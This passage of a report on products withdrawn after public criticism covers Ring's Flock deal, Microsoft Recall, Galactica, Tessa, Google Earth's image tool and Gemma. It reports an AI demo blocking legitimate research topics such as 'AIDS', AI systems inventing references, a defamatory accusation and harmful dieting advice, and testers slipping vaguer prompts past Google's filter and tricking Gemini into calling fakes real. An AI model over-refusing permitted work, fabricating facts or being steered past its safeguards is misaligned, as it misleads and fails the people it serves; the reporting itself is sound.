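Ring did not connect the two events. Ring (2026) stated that a "comprehensive review" had shown the integration would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", and that both companies had decided to cancel it. This may be true, but it can't be checked because Ring has not published an estimate of the work.

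Flock gave a different reason on the same day. In *An Update on Ring Partnership* (2026), it described long discussions with customers, officials and community groups about accountability and lawful use, and said the companies had cancelled the integration "based on that engagement". By March, a Flock spokesperson was also citing limited resources, Gioino reports in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (2026). Both reasons could be true if the safeguards people wanted would have made the project more expensive, though neither company has claimed this. In its first explanation, Flock came close to admitting that public opinion mattered, but it sells to public officials, so it had a reason to look responsive to them.

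The only internal message that reporters have obtained is an email that Ring's founder and chief executive, Jamie Siminoff, sent to all staff in October 2025. He wrote that the company had introduced Search Party "first for finding dogs", according to 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand 'Search Party' Surveillance Beyond Dogs*. He also wrote that he could see a future in which Ring would "zero out crime in neighborhoods". Ring answered that he had been describing the long-term potential of several features together, and that Search Party does not use human biometrics, according to Android Authority. The email is good evidence that viewers had not simply imagined a wider purpose, but it contains nothing about why Ring dropped Flock four months later.

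Four days between the advertisement and the cancellation is very little time for a comprehensive review, so the review either began before the advertisement or was not comprehensive. If it began earlier, the anger in January over Flock and ICE is a more likely cause than the lost-dog advertisement. Ring also had Axon in place, so it could drop Flock without losing Community Requests. Most likely, the dispute over immigration had already made Flock a liability, and the reaction to the advertisement determined when Ring acted.

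### Cities that left Flock

Some coverage linked city governments' decisions to leave Flock to the same chain of events, but those decisions are better evidence that Flock was already in trouble than that Ring set an example. Gioino counted at least 30 cities that had cancelled contracts, but the count starts at the beginning of 2025, more than a year before the advertisement. Ferndale, Michigan, ended its contract on 13 November 2025. On the day of Ring's announcement, The Record's *Ring ends partnership plans with Flock days after privacy blowback* noted that several cities had recently left.

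| City | What it did | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ferndale, Michigan | Ended the contract in November 2025 | Residents' concerns; police began to look for another supplier of plate readers |
| Flagstaff, Arizona | Ended the contract | "Community outrage", according to the mayor, who had had high hopes for the cameras |
| Santa Cruz, California | Council voted to end the contract; eight cameras went out of use | Agencies outside California had been able to search the city's data, in breach of two state laws |
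| Windsor, Connecticut | Among the cities Gioino lists as suspending or ending contracts | None stated; an official called the cameras useful but only one tool among several |

Eugene, Oregon, and Hillsborough, North Carolina, also cancelled their contracts with Flock. In Boston, the police department and the state ACLU instead demanded changes to a contract clause that let Flock disclose police data for investigations. Santa Cruz had the firmest grounds for cancelling, because Flock had told the city about the breach. Flock said it had since blocked out-of-state and immigration-related searches there, but the council cancelled anyway.

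Ferndale's police wanted the same technology from a new supplier, so they objected to Flock itself. Ring similarly dropped Flock but kept its channel for police requests. Flock's business survived these losses. It operates in more than 5,000 American cities, so 30 cancellations amount to less than 1 percent.

### What Ring kept

Markey called the cancellation "a good first step" and repeated his demand about face recognition. Two weeks later Krishnamoorthi (2026), a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to Siminoff about Search Party and the risk of mass surveillance. Minnesota legislators took up privacy bills after the advertisement, as Stromberg described in *The "Search Party" Backfire*. Siminoff gave a round of interviews that Holman (2026), in The New York Times, called an "apology tour". He conceded that the advertisement should not have included maps of cameras scanning a neighbourhood,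 but told Gioino that people had "made their own narrative of how it works".

Ring withdrew none of the features its critics had named.

| Feature | Default for camera owners | Main objection | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Party | On | The same search could look for people | Running, still on by default |
| Community Requests | Requests appear, but sharing is a choice | Police get home video without a warrant | Running, through Axon |
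| Familiar Faces | Off | Passers-by cannot refuse | Running, but not in Illinois and a few other places with strict laws on face data |
| Flock integration | Never launched | Possible help to immigration enforcement | Cancelled |

Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now* still listed Search Party among the features that owners have to switch off themselves. In June 2026 a class action accused Ring of collecting visitors' facial data through Familiar Faces without their consent, according to Hale in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (2026). In October one proposed class action against Amazon and two against Google over similar features were before the courts, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026), a blog post that relays CNET's reporting. Amazon and Google have switched the features off in Illinois,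 whose biometric privacy law had cost Facebook $650 million. Ring had also left Texas and Portland, Oregon, out of the launch of Familiar Faces because of their laws on biometric data or face recognition. These laws kept the feature out of a few places, which Markey's letters had not done anywhere.

Ring's one large change of defaults is Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE), which it announced in August 2026, began rolling out in September and plans to make the default for every customer. Before TAKE, Ring's cloud services could open customers' videos by default. Under TAKE, the key that locks the video changes every five minutes, and Ring keeps its own copy in an isolated part of Amazon's cloud, for use only in features the owner has switched on. After 24 hours, Ring overwrites the material that the key came from with a one-way calculation so that it cannot rebuild the key, according to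 Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026). The owner's phone keeps a lasting copy and can temporarily share it with Ring, for instance to play an old clip.

Ring's privacy policy now states that it can give police non-video information about a customer but not recordings that TAKE protects, according to TechRepublic's *Ring's New TAKE Encryption Deletes Video Keys Without Giving Up AI Features*. Fight for the Future disagrees in part in *Ring = ICE*, arguing that police can still ask for video during the 24 hours. The group still called the change a victory for campaigners, but urged owners to choose the stricter end-to-end option, under which Ring never holds a key. Either way, TAKE protects the owner's video from Ring and from people who ask Ring for it, but it does not let a courier decide whether the doorbell learns her face, and it leaves Search Party on.

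### Why Ring dropped the partner

Cancelling the integration took nothing away from anyone, since no customer had used it, no video had been shared, and police forces with Axon's software could still post requests. Ring could also announce the cancellation as a joint decision, so neither company had to admit a mistake. Keeping the partnership, however, had a cost that could be traced directly to it. BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott* reports that some customers got refunds from Amazon by arguing that the partnership had changed the terms on which they bought their cameras.

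Ring would have lost much more by giving up Search Party. It had just paid for a Super Bowl advertisement to promote it, and Siminoff predicted in his email that the feature's foundation would become "one of the most important pieces of tech" for the company's mission. Even making Search Party opt-in would have damaged it, because a search across a neighbourhood needs many cameras. If a lost dog passed five houses with Ring cameras and only 10 percent of owners had opted in, the chance that at least one camera was searching would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If the feature were on by default and 5 percent had opted out, the chance would be almost 100 percent. These percentages are invented, but the gap explains why Ring would defend the default that EFF attacked.

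Ring uses Familiar Faces, its face recognition feature, to help sell subscriptions. Google's Nest cameras also recognise faces, and in October 2026 Apple announced cameras and a doorbell that do too. If Ring dropped the feature, customers who wanted it could buy it elsewhere.

The cancellation addressed objections to Flock that people had raised since the autumn, so it was more than a diversion. Markey and EFF also wanted changes to Ring features already in use, but Ring made concessions on those only where state or city law restricted face recognition.

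## Microsoft Recall: withdrawn, redesigned and released

Ring kept the features its critics had named but dropped a partner. Microsoft also kept the product that critics attacked, a Windows 11 feature called Recall, but rebuilt much of it before release. It announced Recall on 20 May 2024, pulled it from the planned release 24 days later, and released the rebuilt version in April 2025. No regulator or court had ordered the withdrawal or the redesign.

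### How Recall works

Every few seconds, Recall takes a picture of the screen, which Microsoft calls a snapshot. Software on the computer reads any text in the snapshot and stores it with details such as the time and the window's title. It also converts the snapshots and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for things that have similar meanings. A user who types "red barn" can then find a picture of one they saw last month, even if those words weren't on the page.

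All of this happens on the computer itself, and Microsoft does not receive the snapshots. Recall therefore runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip that can perform at least 40 trillion AI calculations a second. Storing the snapshots locally addresses the worry that Microsoft would read them, but malware, thieves and other members of the household may still be able to get into the computer.

### The first design

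Microsoft planned to ship Recall on 18 June 2024, turned on unless the buyer switched it off during setup. Microsoft warned on its question-and-answer page, which the security researcher Kevin Beaumont quoted, that Recall would not hide "information such as passwords or financial account numbers".

Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, got the software running on an ordinary computer before the release. In *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, which Willison (2024) linked to on 1 June, Beaumont reported that Recall wrote all the text it read into a plain database file in the user's folder. Microsoft had stressed that the data was encrypted, but the encryption protected it only against someone who stole the laptop. Once the owner signed in, Windows decrypted the files for any program the owner ran, including malicious ones. Criminals already use programs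 called infostealers to copy saved passwords from thousands of computers at a time, and they would only have had to add the Recall database to the files these programs copy.

Several days of Recall data took up about 90 kilobytes. If "several" means five, three months would take up about 1.6 megabytes, less than many phone photos. Beaumont tried an off-the-shelf infostealer on his own machine. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to respond, and by then the infostealer had already taken the Recall data. He also found that messages stayed in the database after he deleted them in the app, and that Recall captured messages set to disappear. Privacy specialists told him they feared for people living with abusive partners.

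Beaumont had tested Recall on hardware it was not meant for, so it might have been safer on a real Copilot+ PC. But Microsoft soon announced that it had "encrypted the search index database", which amounts to conceding his main point. By 5 June another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, had published TotalRecall, a tool that demonstrated how Recall's data could be stolen (Help Net Security, *TotalRecall shows how easily data collected by Windows Recall can be stolen*, 2024). Outsiders found these faults within two weeks of Recall's announcement. Microsoft could have heard about them earlier, but according to the analysts Directions on Microsoft (2024), it had given Recall little or no outside testing because it wanted a launch-day surprise.

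### The withdrawal

On 7 June Microsoft made Recall opt-in and promised stronger encryption and a sign-in check. On 13 June, five days before Copilot+ PCs went on sale, it withdrew Recall from the launch and said volunteers in its Windows Insider testing programme would get it first.

Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) contains the announcements of 7 and 13 June and gives unusually direct evidence of the cause. On 7 June, the company presented its changes as a response to feedback and wrote that it had "heard a clear signal" that people should find it easier to choose. On 13 June, its explanation was vaguer and referred to its standards for quality and security.

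Microsoft had other reasons to be careful that month. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told staff in May to put security ahead of other priorities. On the day of the withdrawal, a House committee was questioning the company's president, Brad Smith, about how Chinese hackers had got into US officials' email. *Recall feature in Microsoft Copilot+ PCs raises privacy and security concerns* (Paganini, 2024) reported on 24 May that Britain's data protection regulator had also begun asking about Recall. *Microsoft backtracks on Windows Recall feature amid industry outcry* (Fitzmaurice) described these as inquiries, which fall well short of an order. The outcry was probably the deciding factor in the withdrawal, because the changes of 7 June addressed the researchers' complaints almost one by one, but it would have had less force if Microsoft had not already been under attack over security.

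Neowin reported that Microsoft first promised the test version within weeks, then in October, but it reached testers in November. According to Thurrott's *Recall and Click to Do Launch in Preview for Dev Channel Testers*, Recall was now off by default and required at least one biometric sign-in option, such as a fingerprint. The general release followed in April 2025.

### What Microsoft changed

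Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described the new design in September. Recall now encrypts each snapshot with its own key and processes the data in an enclave, a part of the computer's memory that even Windows and its administrators cannot read. A security chip protects the keys. To search the history, the user must confirm their identity through Windows Hello, which uses a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. The enclave then decrypts what the user asked for and passes it to the program that displays it. The permission expires after a while, and the user must sign in again. Microsoft also paid an outside firm to review the design and try to break in.

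| | First design, 2024 | Released design, 2025 | Objection it answered | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | On unless the buyer refused | Off until the user turns it on | People would be recorded without having really chosen it | The user chooses, but the people who write to them do not |
| Encryption | Protected a stolen laptop, but not a running one | Separate keys, held in an enclave | Malware could copy one readable file | Data leaves the enclave whenever the user views it |
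| Sign-in | The ordinary Windows login | Windows Hello each session | Anyone at an unlocked computer could browse the history | A PIN also works after setup |
| Filtering | None for passwords or account numbers | On by default for passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers | Recall would collect what thieves most want | Mistakes, and everything private that is not a number or password |
| Removal | Off switch | Users can uninstall it | Distrust of a recorder built into Windows | Recall on other people's computers |

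### Tests of the new version

Recall's filter for sensitive information worked only some of the time. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, described a test in which the filter blocked bank routing and account numbers but let Recall save pages showing the account balance. It blocked files that contained the word "username" or "password" but not lists of credentials without those words. It also blocked a US Social Security number after "My SS#" but not one after "Soc:". The filter apparently relies on nearby words to identify sensitive information, so it misses information labeled in unexpected ways.

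The tester could also view the whole history from another computer through remote-control software, using only the PIN. Microsoft allows a PIN so that users don't lose their data if a fingerprint reader or camera breaks. Beaumont tested Recall again in 2025 and likewise criticised the four-digit PIN and the filter, according to Futurism's *Total Recall*. PIN access is a serious gap for the people his contacts had worried about, since an abusive partner is more likely than a distant hacker to know the PIN.

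In 2026 Hagenah examined the released version and called the encryption sound and the enclave "rock solid", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. But once the user had signed in, malware running under the same account could collect the decrypted snapshots and text on their way to the screen. It could also get some material without any sign-in. Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on 6 March, and the company closed the case on 3 April because the behaviour fell within Recall's documented design. Microsoft security executive David Weston said the findings "do not represent a bypass of a security boundary", according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks*.

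The disagreement is about whether a program running as the user counts as an intruder. Windows generally lets such programs reach each other's data, and by that standard Microsoft is right. But Microsoft also said in 2024 that the sign-in rules restricted malware trying to "ride along" with the user, and Hagenah's tool rode along in much the same way. The redesign is still a large improvement, because an infostealer could have taken the whole history from the first version in seconds, without waiting for anyone to open Recall.

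Some large organisations considered the fixes insufficient. In an April 2025 notice, shortly before the general release, the University of Pennsylvania said it had found "substantial and unacceptable" security, legality and privacy problems. John Mulhern, who signed the notice, wrote that Recall was the university's only significant objection to Copilot+ PCs. The university blocks Recall on computers it manages. The University of Guelph's *Statement on Microsoft Recall* (2025) announced a similar block.

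### Repairable objections and objections to purpose

An objection is repairable if a company can meet it without changing the product's purpose. An objection to the purpose itself would still apply if the product worked perfectly. Recall's readable database and on-by-default setting were repairable faults. Beaumont, the most prominent critic, thought Recall could be an interesting optional feature for a small group of users. He advised Microsoft to withdraw it, rework it and release it later, which is roughly what the company did.

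Even if Recall worked perfectly, it would still save other people's messages. If Anna writes to Ben, her words appear on Ben's screen and Recall stores them. Ben can pause it, exclude an app or delete a snapshot, but Anna has none of these controls and may not know that Ben uses Recall. Microsoft gave the user, Ben, a choice, but the subject, Anna, is in the same position as a courier recorded by a Ring doorbell.

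A sender's risk of being recorded is higher in group chats. Suppose one person in 50 has Recall on. In a chat with 20 other members, the chance that at least one of them is recording is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. Making Recall opt-in reduces the share of people who use it, but the sender's risk still depends on other people's choices.

In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows 11 app by default, which keeps its messages out of Recall. Signal marks the window as copyrighted video, a label that normally stops people from copying films. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that Microsoft had given developers no proper way to keep an app out of Recall, although Recall already excluded private browser windows. The block also stops ordinary screenshots and can interfere with screen readers for blind users, so Signal lets people turn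 it off after a warning. A sender's messages are therefore protected only while the recipient leaves the block on. Signal's *Screen Security* help page still lists it as the default. The Brave browser and the ad blocker AdGuard also block Recall.

Microsoft could reduce this part of the problem further by excluding every messaging app unless its developer agreed to be included. Recall would still capture email, shared documents and video calls, and if it excluded those too, it would no longer be a record of what the user had seen. Another objection is that lawyers can demand a record once it exists, which encryption does not prevent. Texas A&M University recommends disabling Recall partly because its contents are open to legal discovery and public information requests. Similarly, better accuracy did not resolve every objection to police facial recognition.

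Recall shows only that a company can fix poor security and a bad default well enough to release a product, which took Microsoft about ten months. Resolving an objection to a product's purpose requires changing what the product is for. The fixes also did not guarantee that people would want Recall.

### Recall in 2026

In January 2026 Windows Central's *You won* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft believed Recall had failed in its current form, was looking for ways to develop the idea and might drop the name. The sources did not explain whether "failed" meant low use, a bad reputation or something else, and Microsoft has not published how many people turned Recall on. GeekWire (2026) reported that fewer than 10 percent of Windows 11 computers could run Recall in April, which would have kept the number of users low even if everyone had liked it.

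The Copilot+ name is disappearing too. Giret (2026) notes in *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand* that Microsoft did not use it to market its latest Surface computers. Slashdot's *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?* (2026) quotes Windows Central as saying that the Recall launch "pretty much tarnished" the brand. The same passage also says the brand had not caught on with buyers, so Recall may be only part of the reason.

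There is still demand for such tools. In August 2026 OpenAI released Computer History for Mac, a feature that lets ChatGPT remember what users do on their computers. Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity* compared it to Recall.

Microsoft is testing an app called Project Pantheon, which does not record the screen. Users choose what to save and can search it later, according to Huculak (2026) in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*. This would answer the objection about other people's messages much better than encryption did, because users would have to choose to keep each message. But it would give up the automatic memory that was Recall's purpose. It may also revive the worry about cloud storage that Recall settled by storing data locally, since WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) describes Pantheon as a cloud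 program with no launch date yet. Some users dislike even this version, as the headline of TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* shows.

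## False or harmful output: Galactica, Tessa and Google Earth

The next three products drew criticism for their output, as Lee-Luda had for its insults, whereas Recall's critics objected to what it recorded. Meta closed the demo of Galactica, a science model that invented references. A charity shut down Tessa, a chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. Google removed a Google Earth feature that could depict a nuclear plant or a bomb crater in a real place. No law, court or regulator had required any of these withdrawals.

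### Galactica

On 15 November 2022, Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a large language model trained to predict which words come next in a text. Meta had trained it on about 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other reference texts, and offered it to researchers who could no longer keep up with the literature. According to Silicon Republic, the company said Galactica could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge" and write its own papers and encyclopedia articles. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, promised on launch day that a user who typed in some text would get a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything", as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022).

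Galactica's references were its weak point. A search engine can only return a reference that somebody has published, but Galactica generated references the same way it generated other text, a fragment at a time, choosing fragments that tend to occur together. Its references to famous papers, which appeared many times in its training data, were likely to be real. On narrower subjects, it could combine a plausible title with the name of somebody who worked in the field.

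Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked Galactica about subjects he knew. When he entered a phrase about building 3D human figures from a single picture, it returned a nonexistent paper and code repository and credited both to a real researcher. Black complained that the false answers sounded right. Other users got encyclopedia articles on the history of bears in space and the benefits of eating crushed glass. These spread more widely because they were funny, but they were less dangerous than Black's example because nobody would cite them.

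The demo also refused some legitimate queries. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, found that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, according to Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*. Meta had apparently filtered out sensitive topics, which blocked whole fields of research but did not stop the demo from inventing papers in others.

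Meta had disclosed the model's limits on the demo's website, which told people never to follow a language model's advice without checking it. LeCun compared Galactica to driver assistance, which helps a driver but does not replace one. This is a fair description of the model, but it doesn't fit his launch-day promise. Finding relevant references is slow, and Galactica saved less of that work if users had to check that each reference existed.

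Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November. Papers with Code, the Meta project that ran it, thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now". Most reports, including *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), say that Galactica lasted three days, but the notice reproduced in that article is dated two days after the launch.

The official notice did not mention the criticism, but LeCun blamed the critics in a tweet: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" His tweet confirmed that the demo had closed because of them. *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, a letter in a newsletter on AI, also connects the closure with the controversy over false or misleading articles. Meta withdrew only the public's access and kept the models available to researchers.

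### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a large American charity, had run a helpline for more than 20 years, with a few paid staff who trained and supervised up to 200 volunteers. On 31 March 2023, days after the staff won a vote to unionise, NEDA told them that it was closing the helpline and ending their jobs. In a recording obtained by NPR, the chair of the board told them to expect a transition to a chatbot called Tessa around 1 June. The workers called this union-busting. NEDA said that more callers were in crisis, which was too much for volunteers and exposed the charity to legal risk. It later told reporters that a chatbot could not replace people and that Tessa was a separate programme, which is hard to reconcile with the recording.

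Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St Louis, and her colleagues had developed Tessa to deliver a short course on body image, which was meant to prevent eating disorders. The designers had written its messages in advance, and the software chose among them based on the user's replies, so Tessa could send only approved messages. In the team's randomised trial of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, those who had used Tessa worried less about their weight and shape after three and six months than those on a waiting list. But people who rang the helpline were often already ill, so the trial was poor evidence that Tessa could help them.

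On 29 May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, posted on Instagram about a conversation with Tessa. The bot had told her she could recover and lose weight at the same time. It suggested losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she needed, and it recommended regular weighing. A doctor might give the same advice to a patient with obesity, but for somebody recovering from anorexia, counting calories and weighing oneself are often part of the illness.

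A NEDA vice-president replied under the post that Maxwell's account was "a flat out lie", then deleted the comment after Maxwell sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, asked Tessa similar questions and published the similar answers she got. On 30 May NEDA announced that Tessa might have given harmful information and that it had taken the programme down. Pi and colleagues list denying or playing down harm among the common ways organisations respond to challenges over AI. NEDA's denial lasted about a day, because anybody could open Tessa and repeat the question. NEDA still closed the helpline, so it lost both services within days.

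NEDA and its supplier Cass, which hosts mental health chatbots, then disagreed about how a bot with pre-written answers had come to give unscripted advice. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had changed Tessa without the charity's knowledge or approval. Michiel Rauws, who ran Cass, told NPR that a systems upgrade in 2022 had added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI, which composes new sentences, and that NEDA's contract allowed for it. Neither side published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether it allowed the change. By both accounts, Tessa was no longer the program that the researchers had tested.

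The upgrade may not explain all of Tessa's harmful advice. According to NPR, the head of another eating disorders charity had complained in autumn 2022 that Tessa was steering her towards "healthy" snacks and away from "unhealthy" foods. Rauws said the wording came from the bot's scripts, not the generative feature, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. NEDA had this warning roughly seven months before it closed the bot, but still planned to rely on Tessa more.

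Johnson and colleagues count Tessa among their abandoned algorithms and give detailed timelines for it and two other systems. One is a predictive policing pilot in Pittsburgh, which the city also abandoned. The other is Takaful, which decides who receives cash aid in Jordan and was still running when they wrote. The three cases differed greatly in how long people took to discover the harm and how long the owner then took to act, which for Tessa were over a year and one day.

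### Google Earth's image generator

On 30 July 2026 Google added a "create image" button to the web version of Google Earth, its free atlas of satellite and aerial photographs. In the launch announcement, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Google product manager Horowitz (2026) told users to zoom in on a place and "type whatever you want to see". Horowitz suggested showing a class what Pompeii looked like before the eruption, filling an empty lot in Tokyo with shops or adding a cabin to a lakeside plot.

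The button captured the user's current view of the map and sent it, with the typed request, to Nano Banana 2, Google's image generator. It returned an altered version of the scene with the same light, angle and colours, according to Deepfake Watch's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?*. The user could refine the picture with further requests and save it to a private project. Google's help page, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, ruled out downloading the pictures or sharing them outside Google Earth, although users could still take screenshots.

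Henk van Ess, a Dutch specialist in online research, tried the feature that day. He used it to make images of a nuclear plant in Iran, refugees at the Mexican border, a fatal crash on a street in Amsterdam and a bomb crater beside a hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he said in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026). *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature* (Combs, 2026) reproduced one of his pictures, which shows a nuclear reactor that does not exist.

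Reporters got similar results. Brumfiel's colleagues at NPR made an image of Kharg Island, where Iran has a major oil terminal, on fire. The news agency AFP made images of an explosion in Paris and an Islamic State training ground in Syria, according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). Google said it blocked images on harmful topics, but Deepfake Watch reported that BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, found that slightly vaguer requests got past the block.

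Most of the published fakes were tests by people who wanted to show the danger, and they said so when they posted them. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies pictures from wars, reported that other people were already using the feature to create military positions and relabel buildings as schools. None of the examples in the coverage deceived a large audience during the day the feature was available, and the case against it was mainly about future harm.

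Satellite pictures have been good evidence because few organisations can take them and forgers have found them hard to imitate. Deepfake Watch gives the example of flight MH17, the airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Russia's defence ministry produced satellite images about the attack. The investigative group Bellingcat compared them with dated pictures in Google Earth and concluded that they were fakes. Van Ess objected that Google now made fakes "inside the thing people use to check" pictures. Other image generators could have made them too, but this one let a forger start from Google's own picture of the place and get a matching result.

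Forgers were already faking satellite images before Google Earth added the feature. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, somebody pasted AI-generated damage onto a real Google Earth picture of the US Navy's base in Bahrain. Deepfake Watch reported that the fake circulated as a strike on a site in Qatar and got 950,000 views before fact-checkers caught it. Every parked car was in the same place as in the original, which dated from February 2025. According to Brumfiel, real satellite pictures later showed that the base had been damaged, but in a different way. Jake Godin, a senior researcher at Bellingcat, told Brumfiel that the new feature was "just streamlining the process" and that he expected more fakes as a result. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) quoted an account with nearly two million followers that called the damage to the credibility of satellite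 imagery "immediate, catastrophic". Godin's more modest claim has better support.

### Why the watermarks did not settle the matter

Google's first defence was that it had marked the pictures as artificial. According to Google's help page, each picture carried a visible mark and SynthID, a pattern of tiny changes that people cannot see but Google's software can detect. Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, reported that Google had used only digital marks, which viewers would not notice. This looks like a mistake, since Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy* also describes a visible Gemini logo on every picture, and says it was easy to crop out.

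SynthID is harder to remove. Google designed it to survive screenshots and compression, according to The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch*. But Deepfake Watch reported that Google's own checking tool found no SynthID in van Ess's pictures, and that BBC Verify made fakes and tricked Gemini into describing them as real. These were a handful of informal trials, so they don't establish a failure rate.

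Several articles also mentioned that another company's detector rated van Ess's work as almost certainly real, with a 0.8 percent likelihood of AI according to Tech Brew. This is weaker evidence against Google than it seems, because the detector assessed the general appearance of a screen recording that van Ess had posted on X and did not check for SynthID.

| Safeguard | What it was meant to do | What went wrong |
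|---|---|---|
| Block on harmful topics | Stop users from making dangerous scenes | Van Ess met no refusals, and vaguer wording got past the block for BBC Verify |
| Visible Gemini logo | Tell any viewer that the picture was artificial | Users could crop it out |
| SynthID | Let people check a suspicious picture with Google's tools | Google's tools missed it in some tests, and few viewers would check |
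| No download or sharing | Keep the pictures inside Google Earth | Users took screenshots |

Even a watermark that never failed would have left the main problem, which was that viewers had to check images themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), whose author had used the tool to add a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one, criticized Google for this. Someone who scrolls past a burning oil terminal is unlikely to open a second app and ask about it. Labels that people do see may also have less effect than companies hope. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong that ordinary disclaimers often failed to stop people from following harmful AI advice, though her research was about text and applies to satellite images only by analogy.

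A watermark also identifies fakes only from generators that use it, so a picture without SynthID might be a real photograph or might come from another company's software. An official accused of bombing a school can therefore dismiss a genuine picture as AI. He doesn't need to use the tool himself, van Ess wrote in a note that Hong quotes: "He needs everyone to know the tool exists."

### What Google said, and whether the feature has returned

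Google withdrew the feature on 31 July, less than a day after launch according to Hong and under 48 hours after it according to Deepfake Watch. In its announcement, which Schenck (2026) reproduced in full in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*, Google wrote that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world". It said it had seen professionals use the feature well but had also seen screenshots that appeared to break its policies, so it was removing the feature while it worked on "stronger guardrails". It added that the generated pictures had never appeared on the main map for other users.

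The last point was true but did not address the critics' worry about pictures circulating outside Google Earth. In the rest of the statement, Google blamed users for breaking rules, but Schenck noted that it did not say which pictures had broken them or what the new guardrails would block. Some of the screenshots presumably came from van Ess and the reporters, in which case Google was citing its critics' demonstrations as misuse. Even so, the evidence that public criticism caused the withdrawal is better here than in most cases. Google had been promoting the feature the day before, had no replacement ready, and repeated the critics' main argument about trust in its explanation.

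Google described the removal as temporary but had not announced a return by the end of November 2026. It did not immediately answer when Hong asked in August whether the feature would come back. The 12 and 30 November entries in the Google Earth release notes (Google, 2026) concern imported map data.

The Next Web compared the episode with Google's 2024 pause of Gemini's pictures of people, after which the company rebuilt the safeguards and restored the feature. Google Earth's problem is harder to fix. Better filters could refuse an obvious request for a bomb crater, but many fakes begin with a harmless request. Someone could post a picture of rows of white tents and caption it as a festival or a refugee camp. AFP's tests included a warehouse holding vans in Georgia, a state where President Trump has falsely alleged widespread election fraud. No filter could reliably tell that request from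 a developer's. Google could avoid the problem by making the results look like drawings, but it was selling the feature on its realism, and Horowitz had advertised a "photorealistic" cabin and a "hyper-realistic" Pompeii.

### Whether trust explains the cost

The three cases suggest that false output hurts a company most when people rely on the product or its owner for accurate information. Google Earth supports this best because it comes close to a controlled comparison. Google removed the Nano Banana image generator from Google Earth but kept it in its Gemini chatbot, where anybody could ask for a picture of a burning building. The technology was much the same in both products, but of the two, people used only Google Earth to check facts.

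The Tessa case also supports the idea, if "false" includes advice that is wrong for the person who receives it. Its dieting tips stood out because they came from a charity that helps people with eating disorders. Few people would have noticed such common advice from a fitness app. The charity was also about to close its helpline, where a person might have caught the mistake.

Galactica fits less well, because nobody had come to rely on a two-day-old demo, though Meta had invited scientists to. Meta had promised papers with references, and the model failed to meet that standard. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica's launch and kept it online, even though it also invented references. OpenAI had presented it as a chatbot, not as a source of scientific knowledge, which probably mattered. But ChatGPT was also better at conversation and quickly became popular, so OpenAI had much more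 to lose by closing it.

Google's removal of Gemma in 2025 counts against the idea that reliance on a product for the truth explains its withdrawal. Gemma is a family of models for software developers, who could download them or try them on Google's AI Studio website. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote to Google's chief executive to accuse Gemma of defamation. She said that when asked whether she had been accused of rape, it had invented an accusation by a state trooper during a 1987 campaign for the state senate. There had been no such accusation, and she first ran for that office in 1998. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, while leaving it available to developers through other channels, and said it had never intended the model as a consumer tool or for answering factual questions. That explanation was reasonable in that AI Studio was a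 developers' site, but the site was open to the public and the model answered whatever people typed. Few people relied on Gemma for the truth, so the removal probably had more to do with the false answer being about a senator, who could write to the chief executive and expect a reply.

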